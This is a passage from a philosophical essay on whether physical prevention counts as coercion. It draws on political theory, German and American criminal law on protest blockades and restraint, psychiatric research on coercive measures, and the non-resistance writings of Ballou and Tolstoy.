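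Anderson's encyclopedia entry quotes Joel Feinberg as saying that a coercer acquires control of the coercee's "option-switches". The coercer can then prevent the coercee from both refusing the demand and avoiding the unwelcome consequence. Someone who holds the key to a prisoner's cell controls many of the prisoner's options at once.

Prison guards have the same advantage. Rivera lists privileges they can take away, such as reading, telephone calls and visits. If a stranger in the street threatened to stop a man from telephoning his sister, the man could ignore the threat and walk away, but a prisoner has to take the same threat from a guard seriously. Rivera argues that the guards' threats would not be meaningful without the walls that make prisoners depend on the guards.

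Whether the woman has made a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. The man is in the cell and expects to stay there, so on the expected baseline she is offering him something better. If the danger has passed, he ought to be free, so on the moral baseline she is threatening to keep him there wrongfully.

A different condition, "You may leave when you promise not to burn the house", still makes his release depend on giving her what she asks for, though it seems more reasonable because it is connected to her reason for confining him. She would be using the cell only to prevent the fire if she would let him out as soon as the family had moved to safety, whatever he said. If she would still hold him then because he was too proud to promise, she would be using it to make him submit.

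Conditions like these also let a captor shift the blame. According to Anderson's entry, Stephen White argues that someone who makes a conditional threat makes the person threatened responsible for whether it is carried out, and that the person threatened often should not have to bear that responsibility. On the fifth day the woman can tell the man that he is keeping himself in the cell. Governments can say something similar to detained migrants who would be free to leave if they stopped contesting their deportation.

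### The employer on the island

An offer that looks ordinary can also depend on prevention. In *Coercive wage offers*, David Zimmerman (1981) asked whether the wage bargain in a capitalist economy is coercive when a worker must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. Nozick had said it is not, because capitalists act within their rights. Zimmerman rejected this reliance on rights and proposed a different baseline.

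Anderson's entry describes Zimmerman's example of a destitute man stuck on an island, where an employer offers him work for a pittance that will just keep him alive. Compared with having nothing, the job is an improvement. But suppose the employer has been stopping people from building boats. Zimmerman thinks we should then compare the job with what the man could have had without this interference. He could have sailed to the mainland and found something better, so on this view the offer is coercive.

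The employer has prevented only one act, leaving the island, but as with the gate to the well, almost everything else depended on it.

People who think that only threats coerce can reply that any coercion here lies in stopping the boats, and that the employer's offer merely takes advantage of it. Anderson suggests that the dispute may therefore be mostly verbal. But this reply is awkward for the pressure account, because the employer may have stopped the boats by burning timber at night, without threatening anyone. If this was coercion, physical prevention can be coercion. If it was not, a pressure theorist has to say either that the offer itself coerces the man or that he has not been coerced at all, although he works for a pittance because the employer has trapped him there.

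If a storm had destroyed the boats before the employer arrived, Zimmerman would say that the employer may be exploiting the man but is not coercing him. Joan McGregor disagrees. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one in a bargain if the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can affect whether something very bad happens to the weaker, and the stronger takes advantage of this. She does not think it matters who caused the weakness.

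Zimmerman's view fits better with Anderson's distinction between finding a man in a hole and pushing him into it. The woman who demands a field in return for opening the cell has created the need she is exploiting.

### Power held in reserve

Suppose the woman lets the man out after a week and demands nothing. She keeps the cell and a key to his house, and tells him she will lock him up again whenever she thinks it best. Years go by and she never does. He works, sees his children and drinks at the tavern, but he is careful to greet her politely and never argues with her about the price of hay.

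In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference includes physical restraint and obstruction as well as threats and manipulation. The capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. A slave whose kind master always leaves him alone is still dominated, because he can do what he likes only as long as the master lets him.

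Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing makes its holder consider the interests of the people it affects. A police officer may be as able as the woman to put the man in a cell. But if the officer needs legal grounds, has to bring him before a judge and can lose her job for abusing her position, she does not dominate him in the same way, and he can safely be rude to her.

Matthew Kramer objects that Pettit gives too much weight to the mere capacity to interfere. He imagines a gentle giant who could rule everyone in his community but dislikes power and goes to live alone in the hills. The giant is very unlikely to interfere with anyone, so Kramer denies that his strength makes the others less free. Kramer could say that the arsonist loses freedom to the extent that the woman is likely to lock him up for annoying her, because he probably could not both argue with her and sleep at home.

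Anderson's position is closer to Kramer's, since he thinks a large man's strength need not affect his dealings with a small woman who has good reason to believe he will not use it. Pettit would ask what her reason is. If it is only the man's good nature, she has to hope that it lasts, which she has less need to do if the law would reliably protect her from him.

Anderson and Pettit are closer in their views on officials. Anderson says that an official who does only what her role requires does not herself coerce anyone, although the state may be coercing people through her. If she uses her powers at her own discretion or for her own ends, she has the kind of power suited to coercion.

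People held in the same kind of cell can therefore be subject to very different kinds of power. A dissenting opinion in another European Court of Human Rights case, *Ilnseher v. Germany*, available on Lexploria, describes two forms of detention in Nazi Germany. Courts could impose preventive detention on "habitual offenders" in addition to a prison sentence. The SA, the SS and the Gestapo imposed "defensive detention" without judicial oversight, a time limit or any connection to criminal proceedings. A person in defensive detention depended entirely on the will of the organization that held him.

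But the dissent describes both as main instruments of a Nazi "criminal law of the enemy", so a court's involvement is not enough to make detention acceptable. On Pettit's view, a court protects a prisoner from domination only if something makes it consider his interests.

Domination differs from coercion. The woman with the key dominates the man for years, but she may not be coercing him, since she leaves him alone and has not made his confinement depend on any particular act. If he stays polite because he thinks she would lock him up for being rude, her power begins to work like an unspoken threat.

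### Captives who cannot understand a threat

Rivera's account of captivity applies to animals as well as people. Her examples include a prisoner of war, a slave, a member of an extreme cult, a whale at Sea World, a circus elephant and a kidnapped child whose captors sold her to a rug manufacturer. In each case someone controls the movements and choices of a creature that can move intentionally, and benefits from doing so. A man trapped in his house by a landslide is not a captive, because no one is controlling him.

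Because of the condition about benefit, Rivera would not normally call a toddler under his parents' constant control a captive, or a woman with dementia whose carers restrict her movements for her own safety, even if both strongly wanted to get out. Convicts are captives because other people believe that imprisoning them makes everyone else safer. By this standard, the arsonist in the cell is probably a captive too, since the woman confines him to protect the family and not for his own good.

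Whether a restraint benefits someone is a poor measure of how much it controls them. A locked door may prevent as many acts by a woman with dementia as by a convict. Who benefits from locking the door matters to whether locking it is justified, but doesn't change how much it prevents.

Rivera says that captives need not be autonomous or able to deliberate in complex ways, although their captors must be able to deliberate. A whale cannot understand a threat, so on the pressure account an aquarium could control its whole life without coercing it. Rivera concentrates on human beings, but her reason for counting walls as coercive seems to apply to the whale too, since the tank shapes everything it does, whether or not it understands why.

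The same applies to a man too delirious to follow what the woman is saying. If only threats coerce, the people least able to understand what is happening to them are the hardest to coerce, however completely someone controls them.

Barriers can affect what animals try to do, which is a possible reply to the objection that Rivera's argument is about coercing the will and that a whale may not have a will in the relevant sense. Rivera mentions experiments by the psychologist Martin Seligman in which dogs received electric shocks they could not escape. Eventually the dogs failed to jump out of their enclosures even when jumping would have ended the shocks. Dogs that had always been able to escape did not develop this helplessness. The earlier inability to escape changed what the dogs did later, without any threat that required them to understand a proposal.

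### Detaining people before they attack

The woman stopped the arsonist when he was already on his way to the house. It is harder to justify locking someone in a cell because he is likely to attack people later.

*Beyond Crime and Commitment* (Ferzan 2011) begins with a gap in the law. A state can punish responsible people for crimes and confine dangerous people who are mentally ill, but it cannot substantially restrict the liberty of a dangerous person who is responsible for his actions and has not yet committed a crime. Ferzan thinks the criminal law has expanded to fill this gap by covering early preparations that deserve little or no punishment. She also thinks the United States Supreme Court has failed to draw a principled line between the mentally ill and ordinary criminals in trying to define which mental diseases justify confining sexual predators.

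Ferzan draws her solution from the ethics of self-defence. A culpable attacker makes himself liable to defensive force by what he does, so his victim may use force against him. Similarly, she argues, a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him. She calls this "liability to preventive interference".

Under this proposal, it matters how far the arsonist has got. He has not begun anything just because a statistician finds that men of his age, temper and drinking habits often burn down houses, so that finding does not make him liable to interference. If he has bought petrol to burn this particular house, he may well be liable.

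Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, quotes an argument about war that suggests why this difference should matter even when the danger is the same. According to this argument, if a country were spinning a roulette wheel that had a 0.025 probability of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour, the neighbour could act in self-defence. But it could not attack the country merely for arming itself, even if arming made the same damage equally probable. Katz sees a similar problem in detaining people on statistical evidence alone.

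A natural explanation is that a country that is arming can still decide not to fight, whereas the roulette wheel can cause harm without anyone making another decision. The man with the statistics against him can also decide to stay at home, and if the authorities lock him up, they take that choice from him.

The man who has bought petrol can still change his mind too, so Ferzan cannot rely on this explanation alone. She needs to add that he has already done something culpable, and that it is fairer for him than for the family to bear the burden of the danger. Critics who think defensive force requires an imminent attack will still object, because if he bought the petrol for a fire next month, there is time to warn the family, talk to him or guard the house.

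*Moral Liability to Crime-Preventing Neurointervention* gives a stricter condition in the case of a man who has molested children. If there is a significant probability that he will do it again unless restrained, he is liable to necessary and proportionate imprisonment. Because he is responsible for the fact that someone must suffer harm, it is just that he suffers it instead of the children. But the likelihood, or even the certainty, that a person will molest a child does not by itself make him liable.

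This is hard to accept if the harm is certain. If we knew that the arsonist would kill the family tomorrow, few people would let him go just because he had not done anything yet. A defender of the condition could agree that we should lock him up, but say that we would be infringing his rights in order to prevent something much worse. He would then be entitled to the least restrictive confinement that would work, and perhaps to compensation.

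In practice the authorities can only estimate who will commit a crime, and rare crimes are hard to predict. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 men, ten would burn down a house if nobody stopped them. A test correctly identifies nine of the ten, but it also wrongly identifies 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 men. If the authorities locked up everyone the test identified, about 50 of the 59 men confined would never have burned anything. Those 50 could not prove this by their conduct, because confinement would prevent them from setting a fire whether or not they intended to. Requiring evidence that a man had begun to prepare a fire would probably clear most of them.

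The authorities may not need to jail even a man who has begun. They could order him to stay a mile away from the house and lock him up only if he came closer. He would keep his work, his children and the tavern, so the order would control much less of his life. But it is a conditional threat, so an official who had sworn not to coerce anyone, and who accepted the pressure account, would have a reason to jail him instead.

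## How criminal law and psychiatry classify physical prevention

German courts have had to decide whether physically stopping someone is coercion, because coercion (*Nötigung*) is a crime in Germany. Section 240 of the *Criminal Code* (1998) punishes anyone who unlawfully compels another person, by force or by threatening serious harm, to do, tolerate or refrain from something. The American Model Penal Code has separate offences for threats and for physical restraint. Psychiatrists usually call both coercion, although one well-known scale separates them.

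### Two kinds of force

German lawyers traditionally divide force into two kinds. *Vis absoluta*, or absolute force, makes it impossible for the victim to form a decision or carry one out. The woman uses it when she pins the arsonist's arms, drugs him or locks him up. *Vis compulsiva*, or compelling force, leaves the victim able to resist but hurts him until he decides to give in. The woman uses it when she twists the arsonist's arm until he drops the matches. This resembles Bayles's distinction between occurrent and dispositional coercion, except that twisting an arm is already a use of force, not just a threat.

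Under section 240 of the German Criminal Code, force includes both interfering with a person's decision, as with a gun, and preventing them from carrying it out, as with a locked gate. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in its *Mutlangen* decision (1986) that the offence protects people's freedom to make decisions and to carry them out. The judges distinguished force, which harms a person now, from a threat, which announces future harm.

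McCloskey's objection that a person under force does not act has little effect here, because the victim need not have done anything. It is enough that the offender made him put up with something. When a woman holds a man's arms, he puts up with the hold whatever he decides.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the courts came to interpret "force" this broadly in three overlapping steps. At first, they found force only if the offender used physical strength against resistance. Later, they looked for an effect on the victim's body, even if the offender had hardly exerted himself, so secretly giving someone a narcotic counted as force. Finally, they asked only whether the offender had constrained the victim's will.

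The narcotic case resembles the hidden sedative case, which Lucas's test misses. The German judges avoided that problem by including means that prevent resistance, whether the victim has already resisted or the offender only expects it.

### The driver who could have driven on

In 1969 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that protesters who had blocked a tramline over higher fares had used force on the driver, although he could physically have kept going. Stepping onto the track took little strength, but the court thought it put the driver under irresistible psychological pressure.

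Lower courts applied this reasoning to the peace movement. Between 1981 and 1984, protesters against nuclear missiles sat down on roads leading to military bases. In one protest, thirteen people chained themselves together and to posts on both sides of the road, and stayed until the next day, when the police cut the chains. Other groups held up convoys for five to fifteen minutes. They did not resist when the police carried them away, but courts convicted many of them of coercion by force.

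In 1986 the eight judges of Germany's Constitutional Court split equally over whether "force" could include pressure exerted without physical strength, so most of the protesters' complaints failed. The four judges who accepted this reading thought the law should protect people against subtle pressure that works as well as physical strength. They also pointed out that *Gewalt*, the German word for force, is broader than the English "violence" and can refer to power or dominion.

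The other four replied that the sitters had been passive. They argued that if any irresistible constraint were enough, the legislature would not have needed to mention force and threats, because the verb "coerce" already implies constraint. Their reading would also keep force distinct from threats. This is a legal argument for a position like Bayles's and Lamond's.

On 10 January 1995 the Constitutional Court changed its position. *Übungsfall 9 Lösung*, a model answer for law students from HU Berlin, gives the vote as five to three. Five people had sat down in front of a single vehicle. The court held that protesters do not use force if they are merely present and affect the driver only psychologically. It relied on the constitutional rule that an act may be punished only if a law already made it punishable. Judges therefore may not stretch the words of a criminal statute beyond what an ordinary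 citizen could take them to mean.

The name of the offence mattered to the people convicted of it. Social Democratic members complained in a parliamentary question that courts had punished peaceful protesters as violent offenders. The question is printed with the German government's reply, *Aufhebung der verfassungswidrigen Verurteilung friedlicher Demonstranten nach § 240 StGB* (1995).

This ruling almost reverses the pressure account. A driver who stops because he will not run anyone over chooses under pressure, as a robber's victim does, and under the ruling that is why the sitters have not used force on him. They may still have coerced him in the ordinary sense, since the court decided only what "force" means in section 240.

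### The second row of cars

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) responded six months later in *BGH 1 StR 126/95* (1995), a case about a blockade of the motorway between Munich and Stuttgart. Police had stopped three buses at a rest area. The passengers, angry that an administrative court had upheld a ban on a Kurdish demonstration in Augsburg, walked onto the carriageway and stood in front of the traffic.

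The judges accepted that the first drivers might have stopped only for psychological reasons. But the drivers behind them were blocked by stationary cars in front and more cars behind, so they could not have driven on even if the protesters' presence had no psychological effect on them. The court upheld the conviction for coercion because the protesters had deliberately used the first cars to block the rest.

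Lucas would have recognized this test, because it depends on whether the victim could have overcome the obstacle by trying. How much effort the offender makes does not matter. The Bundesgerichtshof observed that a person can coerce someone by turning a key or pulling shut a self-locking door, and it mentioned locking people out as well as in. Locking a gate against someone who has a right to enter can therefore be coercion by force.

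The court also imagined someone who stops the first driver by threatening him. In its view, that person would coerce the first driver by threat and the drivers behind by force, even if they knew nothing about the threat. Under Nozick's conditions, the person would coerce only the first driver, because the others neither know of a threat nor choose to stop to avoid its consequence.

The result is still odd. Protesters sitting in the road use no force on the driver of the first car to arrive, but they do use force on the driver of a second car that stops behind it, although he has never seen them and they have done nothing more. The court left open whether the protesters had instead threatened the first driver by in effect telling him to give way or injure them. That would be an unusual threat, since most of the harm would fall on the people making it.

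The Constitutional Court approved the rule about the second row in 2011. On 15 March 2004, about 40 people had sat down on a road to an American airbase near Frankfurt to protest against the war in Iraq. A local court fined one of them €450. The English summary by the Federal Constitutional Court (2011) explains how the protesters could have used force on drivers they never touched:

1. By sitting on the road, they left the first driver only one lawful course, which was to stop.
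2. When he stopped, his car became a physical obstacle to the drivers behind him.
3. The protesters had put him in this position on purpose, so the law treats the obstacle as their doing.

This reasoning relies on a general rule that someone can commit a crime through an innocent person. The full judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 1 BvR 388/05* (2011), adds that even a layperson can see someone wedged between other people's cars as compelled.

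The Bundesverfassungsgericht nevertheless overturned the decision against the protester. Under the second paragraph of section 240, coercion by force is unlawful only if using force for that purpose is "reprehensible". The lower court had counted the protesters' wish for publicity against them instead of recognizing that they were exercising their freedom of assembly. It also had not considered how long they had blocked the road, whether they had announced the protest, whether drivers could take another route, how urgent the journeys were and how many people were affected. The Bundesverfassungsgericht added that criminal courts must consider whether the people held up have some connection with the subject of the protest, but may not judge whether the cause is good.

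So under German law, a protester can use force to coerce drivers without committing a crime. All eight judges had already agreed in 1986 that force, in the wide sense, does not by itself make a blockade unlawful. This is closer to Kant's view than to the strict rights-based account, because judges can call an act coercive before deciding whether it was justified.

### The climate protesters

Courts faced the same questions again when members of the climate group Letzte Generation ("Last Generation") began blocking roads. According to Verfassungsblog's *Eine Kritik der Zweite-Reihe-Rechtsprechung*, criminal courts took it for granted that the group used force on drivers in the second row of cars and behind. The outcome of the trials depended on whether the blockades were reprehensible, and the courts usually found that they were.

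RAZ e.V.'s *Beweisantrag*, a template for defendants to use in court, cites judgments by local courts in Berlin-Tiergarten and Regensburg in July and August 2024 as acquittals of protesters. The template is meant to show that the rulings conflict, so it doesn't indicate how often protesters win. In the legal opinion *Gutachten Strafbarkeit Sitzblockaden*, Laue considers whether judges should revise their approach in light of the Constitutional Court's 2021 decision on climate protection.

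The critics writing for Verfassungsblog go further and reject the rule about the second row. In their view, force requires an effect on the victim's body, and a car in front of him has none. They mention that Florian Slogsnat defends the rule by appealing to the purpose of the offence. He has the better argument if that purpose includes protecting people's freedom to carry out their decisions, because a driver who cannot move has lost that freedom even if nobody touches him.

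But the critics' proposal matches a difference between the woman's methods. Holding or sedating the arsonist acts on his body, while locking the gate only closes off a space, so under their definition probably only the first two would count as force. Abizadeh's explanation of why force matters also has difficulty accounting for barriers.

A legislature can avoid much of this dispute by choosing different words. Article 181 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) covers compelling someone by force, by threat or by "other restriction of another's freedom to act", so a Swiss prosecutor doesn't have to show that a row of stationary cars is force. But the phrase could cover almost anything that gets in someone's way, so judges have to decide its limits. The four German judges who objected in 1986 thought the legislature should set such limits.

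### Separate offences in the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, many of which adopted parts of it. Its offence of criminal coercion covers only threats. A person commits it by making one of several listed threats, such as to commit a crime or expose a damaging secret, in order to unlawfully restrict someone's freedom of action to that person's detriment.

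Criminal law classifies physical restraint under offenses other than coercion. False imprisonment is knowingly and unlawfully restraining a person so as to interfere substantially with his liberty. It becomes felonious restraint if the offender exposes the victim to a risk of serious injury or holds him in involuntary servitude. Kidnapping requires moving the victim a substantial distance, or isolating him for a substantial period, for one of several listed purposes, such as ransom.

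The table shows how the two codes would classify the woman's five methods if a stranger used them, without justification, to keep an innocent guest from reaching a friend's house.

| What the stranger does | German Criminal Code | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens to shoot the guest if he goes in | Coercion by threat | Criminal coercion |
| Locks the gate | Coercion by force, if reprehensible | Probably neither coercion nor false imprisonment |
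| Pins his arms | Coercion by force | False imprisonment, if the interference is substantial |
| Slips a sedative into his drink | Coercion by force, as well as bodily harm | Assault, and perhaps false imprisonment |
| Locks him in a cell for a week | Deprivation of liberty, a separate offence | False imprisonment or a more serious form of it |

The codes differ most when a stranger stops a guest from entering a gate. Under the Model Penal Code, this is not false imprisonment, because the guest can still go anywhere else. In Germany, it is enough for coercion that the guest wanted to go in and could not. American protesters who sit down on a road would normally be charged with obstructing a highway, which the Model Penal Code treats as a minor offence even if they ignore an officer's warning to move.

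The American drafters did not necessarily accept the pressure account. Their section on duress, which excuses people who commit crimes under pressure, describes a defendant "coerced" by "the use of, or a threat to use, unlawful force". By this they meant force that makes a person give in, such as a beating. If someone else moves the defendant's arm, he doesn't need this excuse, because under another section he has not performed a voluntary act. They gave the offence of criminal coercion a narrow scope partly because other offences already dealt with restraint.

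### Stopping an attacker under the two codes

Neither code would punish the woman for seizing the arsonist's arms at the gate, though the reasons differ. Under German law she has compelled him by force not to light the fire, but she has acted lawfully because section 32 of the *Criminal Code* permits whatever defence is necessary to avert a present and unlawful attack on oneself or someone else.

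The Model Penal Code includes the word "unlawfully" in its definitions of criminal coercion and false imprisonment. If she may lawfully shoot the man to save the family, then she does not threaten a crime by saying that she will shoot, so her act does not meet the code's definition of criminal coercion. This is close to Edmundson's verdict on the policeman. The code also does not count aiming a gun as deadly force if she only wants the man to believe that she will fire if necessary, so it may allow her to aim when it would not allow her to fire.

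The cell is harder to defend under either code. Section 32 stops applying once the attack is over. If the man remains dangerous, the woman would have to rely on the German necessity rule, which applies only if she cannot avert the danger in any other way and the interest she protects substantially outweighs the one she harms. The Model Penal Code explicitly requires someone who confines an attacker in self-defence to take all reasonable steps to release him as soon as she knows she safely can, unless he is under arrest for a crime. A week in a cell might satisfy this rule if the danger lasted a week, but the woman could not keep him locked up until he made a promise about the lower field.

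The codes also differ on the case of the neighbour's brother. He was not attacking anyone when the woman pinned him down, so section 32 did not entitle her to do it. German courts would normally acquit her because she honestly believed in facts that would have justified her, but she would still have wronged the brother. Under the Model Penal Code, her justification depends mainly on what she believed. Since the brother also believes he is being attacked, he may be justified in throwing her off while she is justified in holding him. Readers of Kant will find the German answer more natural, because it doesn't make the brother's right to be let go depend on what the woman believes.

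### Pressure and compulsion in psychiatry

Psychiatrists face attackers who may be too ill to respond to a threat, and patients who refuse treatment without attacking anyone. The psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum (2008), in *Treatment Pressures, Leverage, Coercion, and Compulsion in Mental Health Care*, arranged the ways of getting a patient to accept treatment on a scale of five steps:

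1. *Persuasion*: the clinician discusses the reasons for and against the treatment.
2. *Interpersonal leverage*: the clinician uses the patient's attachment to her, for example by showing that she will be disappointed if he refuses.
3. *Inducement*: she offers him something extra if he agrees.
4. *Threat*: she says that he will lose something if he refuses.
5. *Compulsion*: she uses legal powers to treat him whether he agrees or not.

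Wertheimer's moral baseline distinguishes inducements from threats. A clinic's offer to help a patient with his rent if he takes his medicine is an inducement, unless he was already entitled to the help, in which case the clinic is threatening to withhold it.

Compulsion, the fifth and last step on the scale, works differently from the first four, though the scale suggests it is only more of the same thing. The patient can still say no at the first four steps, but at the fifth, nurses can hold him down and inject him without needing to influence his choice. The title lists coercion and compulsion separately, which fits this difference.

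The scale also concerns pressure to accept treatment, so it has no obvious place for preventing an assault. If a patient swings a chair at another patient and a nurse catches his arm, she is not trying to make him agree to anything. If we put the hold at the top of the scale because it leaves him no choice, a ten-second hold would rank above a threat to keep him in hospital for six months. We should therefore not read the scale as a ranking of how bad each measure is.

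Most researchers who study hospital wards use the word "coercion" more widely. They classify restraint, seclusion and forced medication as "coercive measures", and often call threats and similar pressures "informal coercion". Seclusion means leaving a patient alone in a locked room, and mechanical restraint means strapping him to a bed. In *Use of Coercive Measures During Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Jiří Raboch and colleagues (2010) followed 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries and found that staff used at least one of the three measures on 770 of them, or 38 per cent. The most common reason was aggression towards other people.

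The researchers therefore apply the word "coercive" mostly to measures that resemble the woman's hold, drug and cell, often used in response to an attacker. They aren't accusing the staff of wrongdoing. Their usage fits the enforcement account but is only weak evidence for it, because researchers studying how to reduce restraint need a convenient name for the measures they count, not a theory of what those measures have in common.

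### How coerced patients feel

Researchers usually measure felt coercion with the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, a set of five statements about admission to hospital, none of which uses the word "coercion". Patients say whether it is true that they felt free, chose to come, had control, had more influence than anyone else, and had the idea themselves.

For *Perceived Coercion in Mental Hospital Admission* (1995), Charles Lidz and colleagues interviewed 157 patients within two days of admission. Patients who reported threats or force felt more coerced, but those who reported persuasion or inducements did not. Feeling coerced was also closely related to whether patients thought people had treated them fairly, for instance by listening to them.

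Patients may remember a frightening admission inaccurately, so a later study by the same group, *Factual Sources of Psychiatric Patients' Perceptions of Coercion in the Hospital Admission Process* (1998), compared several accounts of each of 171 admissions. Lidz and colleagues combined medical records with interviews of patients, clinicians and others involved. Legal force, orders, threats and shows of force all correlated strongly with feeling coerced. Together, the factors in their analysis accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in patients' coercion scores.

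These results suggest that patients experience force, like threats, as coercion and not merely as a loss of options. But we can't determine from the study how much each contributes to that experience, because people who used force had typically tried other pressures too. A patient whom police carry into hospital has usually been told several times that he must come. Separating the two effects would require comparing patients who faced only force with similar patients who faced only threats, and researchers could hardly assign people to those groups at random.

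Jan Bergk and colleagues (2011) compared two physical measures by studying about a hundred psychiatric patients in Germany whom staff had either locked in a room or strapped down, some of them assigned to one measure or the other at random. Soon afterwards, the two groups rated the experience as about equally coercive and distressing. When Tilman Steinert and colleagues (2013) interviewed about sixty of the patients a year later, those who had been strapped down remembered it more negatively than those who had been locked in a room. Many patients had dropped out by then, but the result gives some support to the idea that restraining a person's body is worse for him than confining him to a room.

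Patients' legal status often doesn't match how coerced they feel. Brian O'Donoghue and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospital Admission*, interviewed 161 patients in three hospitals. Of those who had come in voluntarily, 22 per cent felt about as coerced as most of the involuntary patients did. Some had arrived under mental health law and then agreed to stay, perhaps because they expected the hospital to keep them anyway, much as a customer might walk out of a bar because the bouncer would otherwise carry her.

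A defender of the pressure account can accept all these findings. The MacArthur scale covers control, choice and freedom, and a patient whom nurses have strapped to a bed has little of each. He would give the same answers whether the nurses had coerced him or only made him unfree. Researchers can therefore use the scale to show that physical restraint takes away a patient's sense of control, which is a strong reason to avoid restraint, but not to determine whether losing control in this way is coercion.

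The finding about fairness is just as hard to interpret. Suppose nurses hold two patients equally firmly but explain what they are doing only to the second, and he feels less coerced. A rights-based theorist could say that the nurses did coerce him less, because they respected more of his rights. Anderson could say that they coerced both patients equally and that the explanation made it easier to bear. Asking more patients how coerced they felt would not tell us which view is right.

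Feelings are also a poor guide when a person doesn't know what someone has done to him. A patient who has never tried his ward door may not realize the staff have locked it, and one who has drunk a sedative in his tea may think he just fell asleep. Both might report that nobody had coerced them. Under section 240, slipping someone a sedative can be coercion by force even if he never finds out.

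## What a rule against coercion forbids when someone attacks

The woman's oath never to coerce anybody is invented, but people have tried to live by similar rules. In the nineteenth century some American Christians called themselves non-resistants, after Jesus's instruction in the Sermon on the Mount to "resist not evil". Adin Ballou, a Massachusetts minister who founded a utopian community called Hopedale, thought that a non-resistant could hold down a violent madman. Leo Tolstoy, who admired Ballou, disagreed.

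### Ballou's rule against injury

Ballou explains in *Christian Non-Resistance* (1846) that he had given up only resisting injury with injury. He expected opponents to say that "non-resistance" was therefore the wrong word. He answered that temperance campaigners used "total abstinence" to mean giving up liquor as a drink, while still allowing it as a medicine.

He approved of what he called uninjurious force, such as restraining a madman, holding a delirious patient on his bed, stopping a child from tearing out his weaker brother's hair, or using one's strength to prevent a rape. He also thought one may step between a killer and his victim, even if it means dying.

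Ballou used "injury" to mean any influence or force that destroys or impairs a person's life, body, mind, moral sense or overall welfare, whether or not the person deserves it. On this definition, an official who cuts off a criminal's sound hand as a punishment injures him. A surgeon who cuts off a diseased hand to save a life does not injure the patient, because the patient had already lost the use of the hand. Ballou rejected the definition in some dictionaries of an injury as harm done unjustly. Rights-based theorists, by contrast, make justice part of the meaning of "coercion".

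Ballou also held that whether an act injures someone does not depend on that person's will. He granted that confining a dangerous man crosses his will, limits his freedom and hurts his feelings, and that the man might even prefer a beating. He still denied that confinement is an injury, because people in that condition are poor judges of what is good for them. He wrote that it is good for them to be "crossed, restrained, coerced, and reproved", as long as nobody injures them, so his rule does not forbid coercion as such.

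Ballou's rule gives much the same results in the arsonist's case as a rule based on the pressure account, though for different reasons. The woman may lock the gate and hold the man's arms. She may probably confine him too, since Ballou thought that a man with dangerous passions might need keepers. It is doubtful whether she may sedate him, because the sedative would impair his mind for a few hours. She may not shoot him, so she cannot sincerely threaten to.

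If she can hold the man only by breaking his arm, she must let go, and the family may burn. Ballou accepted this: "What cannot be done un-injuriously must be left undone." He thought such cases were mostly imaginary, and pointed out that gentle methods had worked far better than injurious ones with the insane. That is weak evidence about arsonists, because the keepers in an asylum usually outnumber their patient and control the building, while the woman is alone in a lane.

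Ballou measured injury by a person's real good, not by his wishes, so his rule also gives little protection against someone who feels sure what that good is. The woman who hides her friend's passport to keep him out of a monastery could say that she has gone against his wishes without injuring him.

Ballou was more suspicious of governments. His *Non-Resistance in Relation to Human Governments* (1839) defined human government as the will of man exercising absolute authority over man "by means of cunning and physical force". But other non-resistants applied the idea of uninjurious force to the work of the state. A tract reprinted by The Libertarian Labyrinth (2020) argues that police could arrest criminals without injuring them, and could break up a riot by promptly putting their "physical strength" and moral authority in its way. It also argues for replacing punishment with reformatory discipline.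 A community of non-resistants could therefore have seized the arsonist and held him while it reformed him.

### Tolstoy's refusal

Tolstoy once told an American visitor that Ballou was the greatest American writer, but Tolstoy's own rule was stricter than Ballou's. *Leo Tolstoi's Christian Pacifism* (1987) reports that he was advising absolute non-resistance to evil by 1883 and later rejected the state and its coercive apparatus.

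In 1889 Tolstoy wrote to Ballou's friend Lewis Wilson that a true Christian would rather let a madman kill him than take away the madman's liberty. Ballou defended his exception for madmen. Tolstoy replied in February 1890 that "the great sin is the compromise in theory". He thought people always fall short of Christ's ideal in practice, but should not lower it to make it attainable. He regarded force against a madman, however kind, as such a compromise, and added that it is hard to say exactly who is mad.

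Someone the madman is attacking can answer that they are willing to die, but this does not help the family asleep in the house, who have not agreed to die for the woman's principles. Tolstoy knew that other people might die because of his rule, and he thought breaking Christ's law was worse than death.

Evlampiev and Yue (2024), in *Leo Tolstoy's Principle of Non-Resistance to Evil by Violence and Its Criticism*, explain that Tolstoy rejected force but wanted people to resist evil actively, through kindness and love. His reasons changed over time. In the early 1880s he presented non-resistance as a moral commandment for everyone. Later he distinguished an "animal" life, in which people pursue their own interests, from a "divine" life in unity with others and with God. In his later view, someone living the divine life can see the distant consequences of their actions, and sees that violence,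 even for a good purpose, eventually leads only to bad results. Such a person can also affect a criminal directly, through the spirit the two share.

Tolstoy's story *The Forged Coupon* shows how he imagined this. A peasant called Stepan has murdered several people, including children, when he attacks an old woman, Maria Semenovna. She doesn't resist, and she pities him for ruining his soul. Her face haunts him until he confesses. In prison he becomes a religious teacher, and under his influence people give up their usual cruelties, including an executioner who refuses to do his job.

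The story is a poor guide for the woman at the gate. Stepan's conversion comes too late to save Maria Semenovna, and the only death she accepts is her own. If only people who have reached the divine life can see distant consequences, an ordinary person also cannot check Tolstoy's claim about them.

However, Tolstoy was less severe about people who use force than his rule suggests. According to Evlampiev and Yue, he wrote late in life that a person's first impulse on seeing violence is naturally to oppose it, and that acting on this impulse is unreasonable but not absurd. He condemned the attempt to justify it afterwards. If the woman grabbed the arsonist without thinking, Tolstoy might have forgiven her more readily than someone who later argued that she was right.

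### Ilyin on cutting an act short

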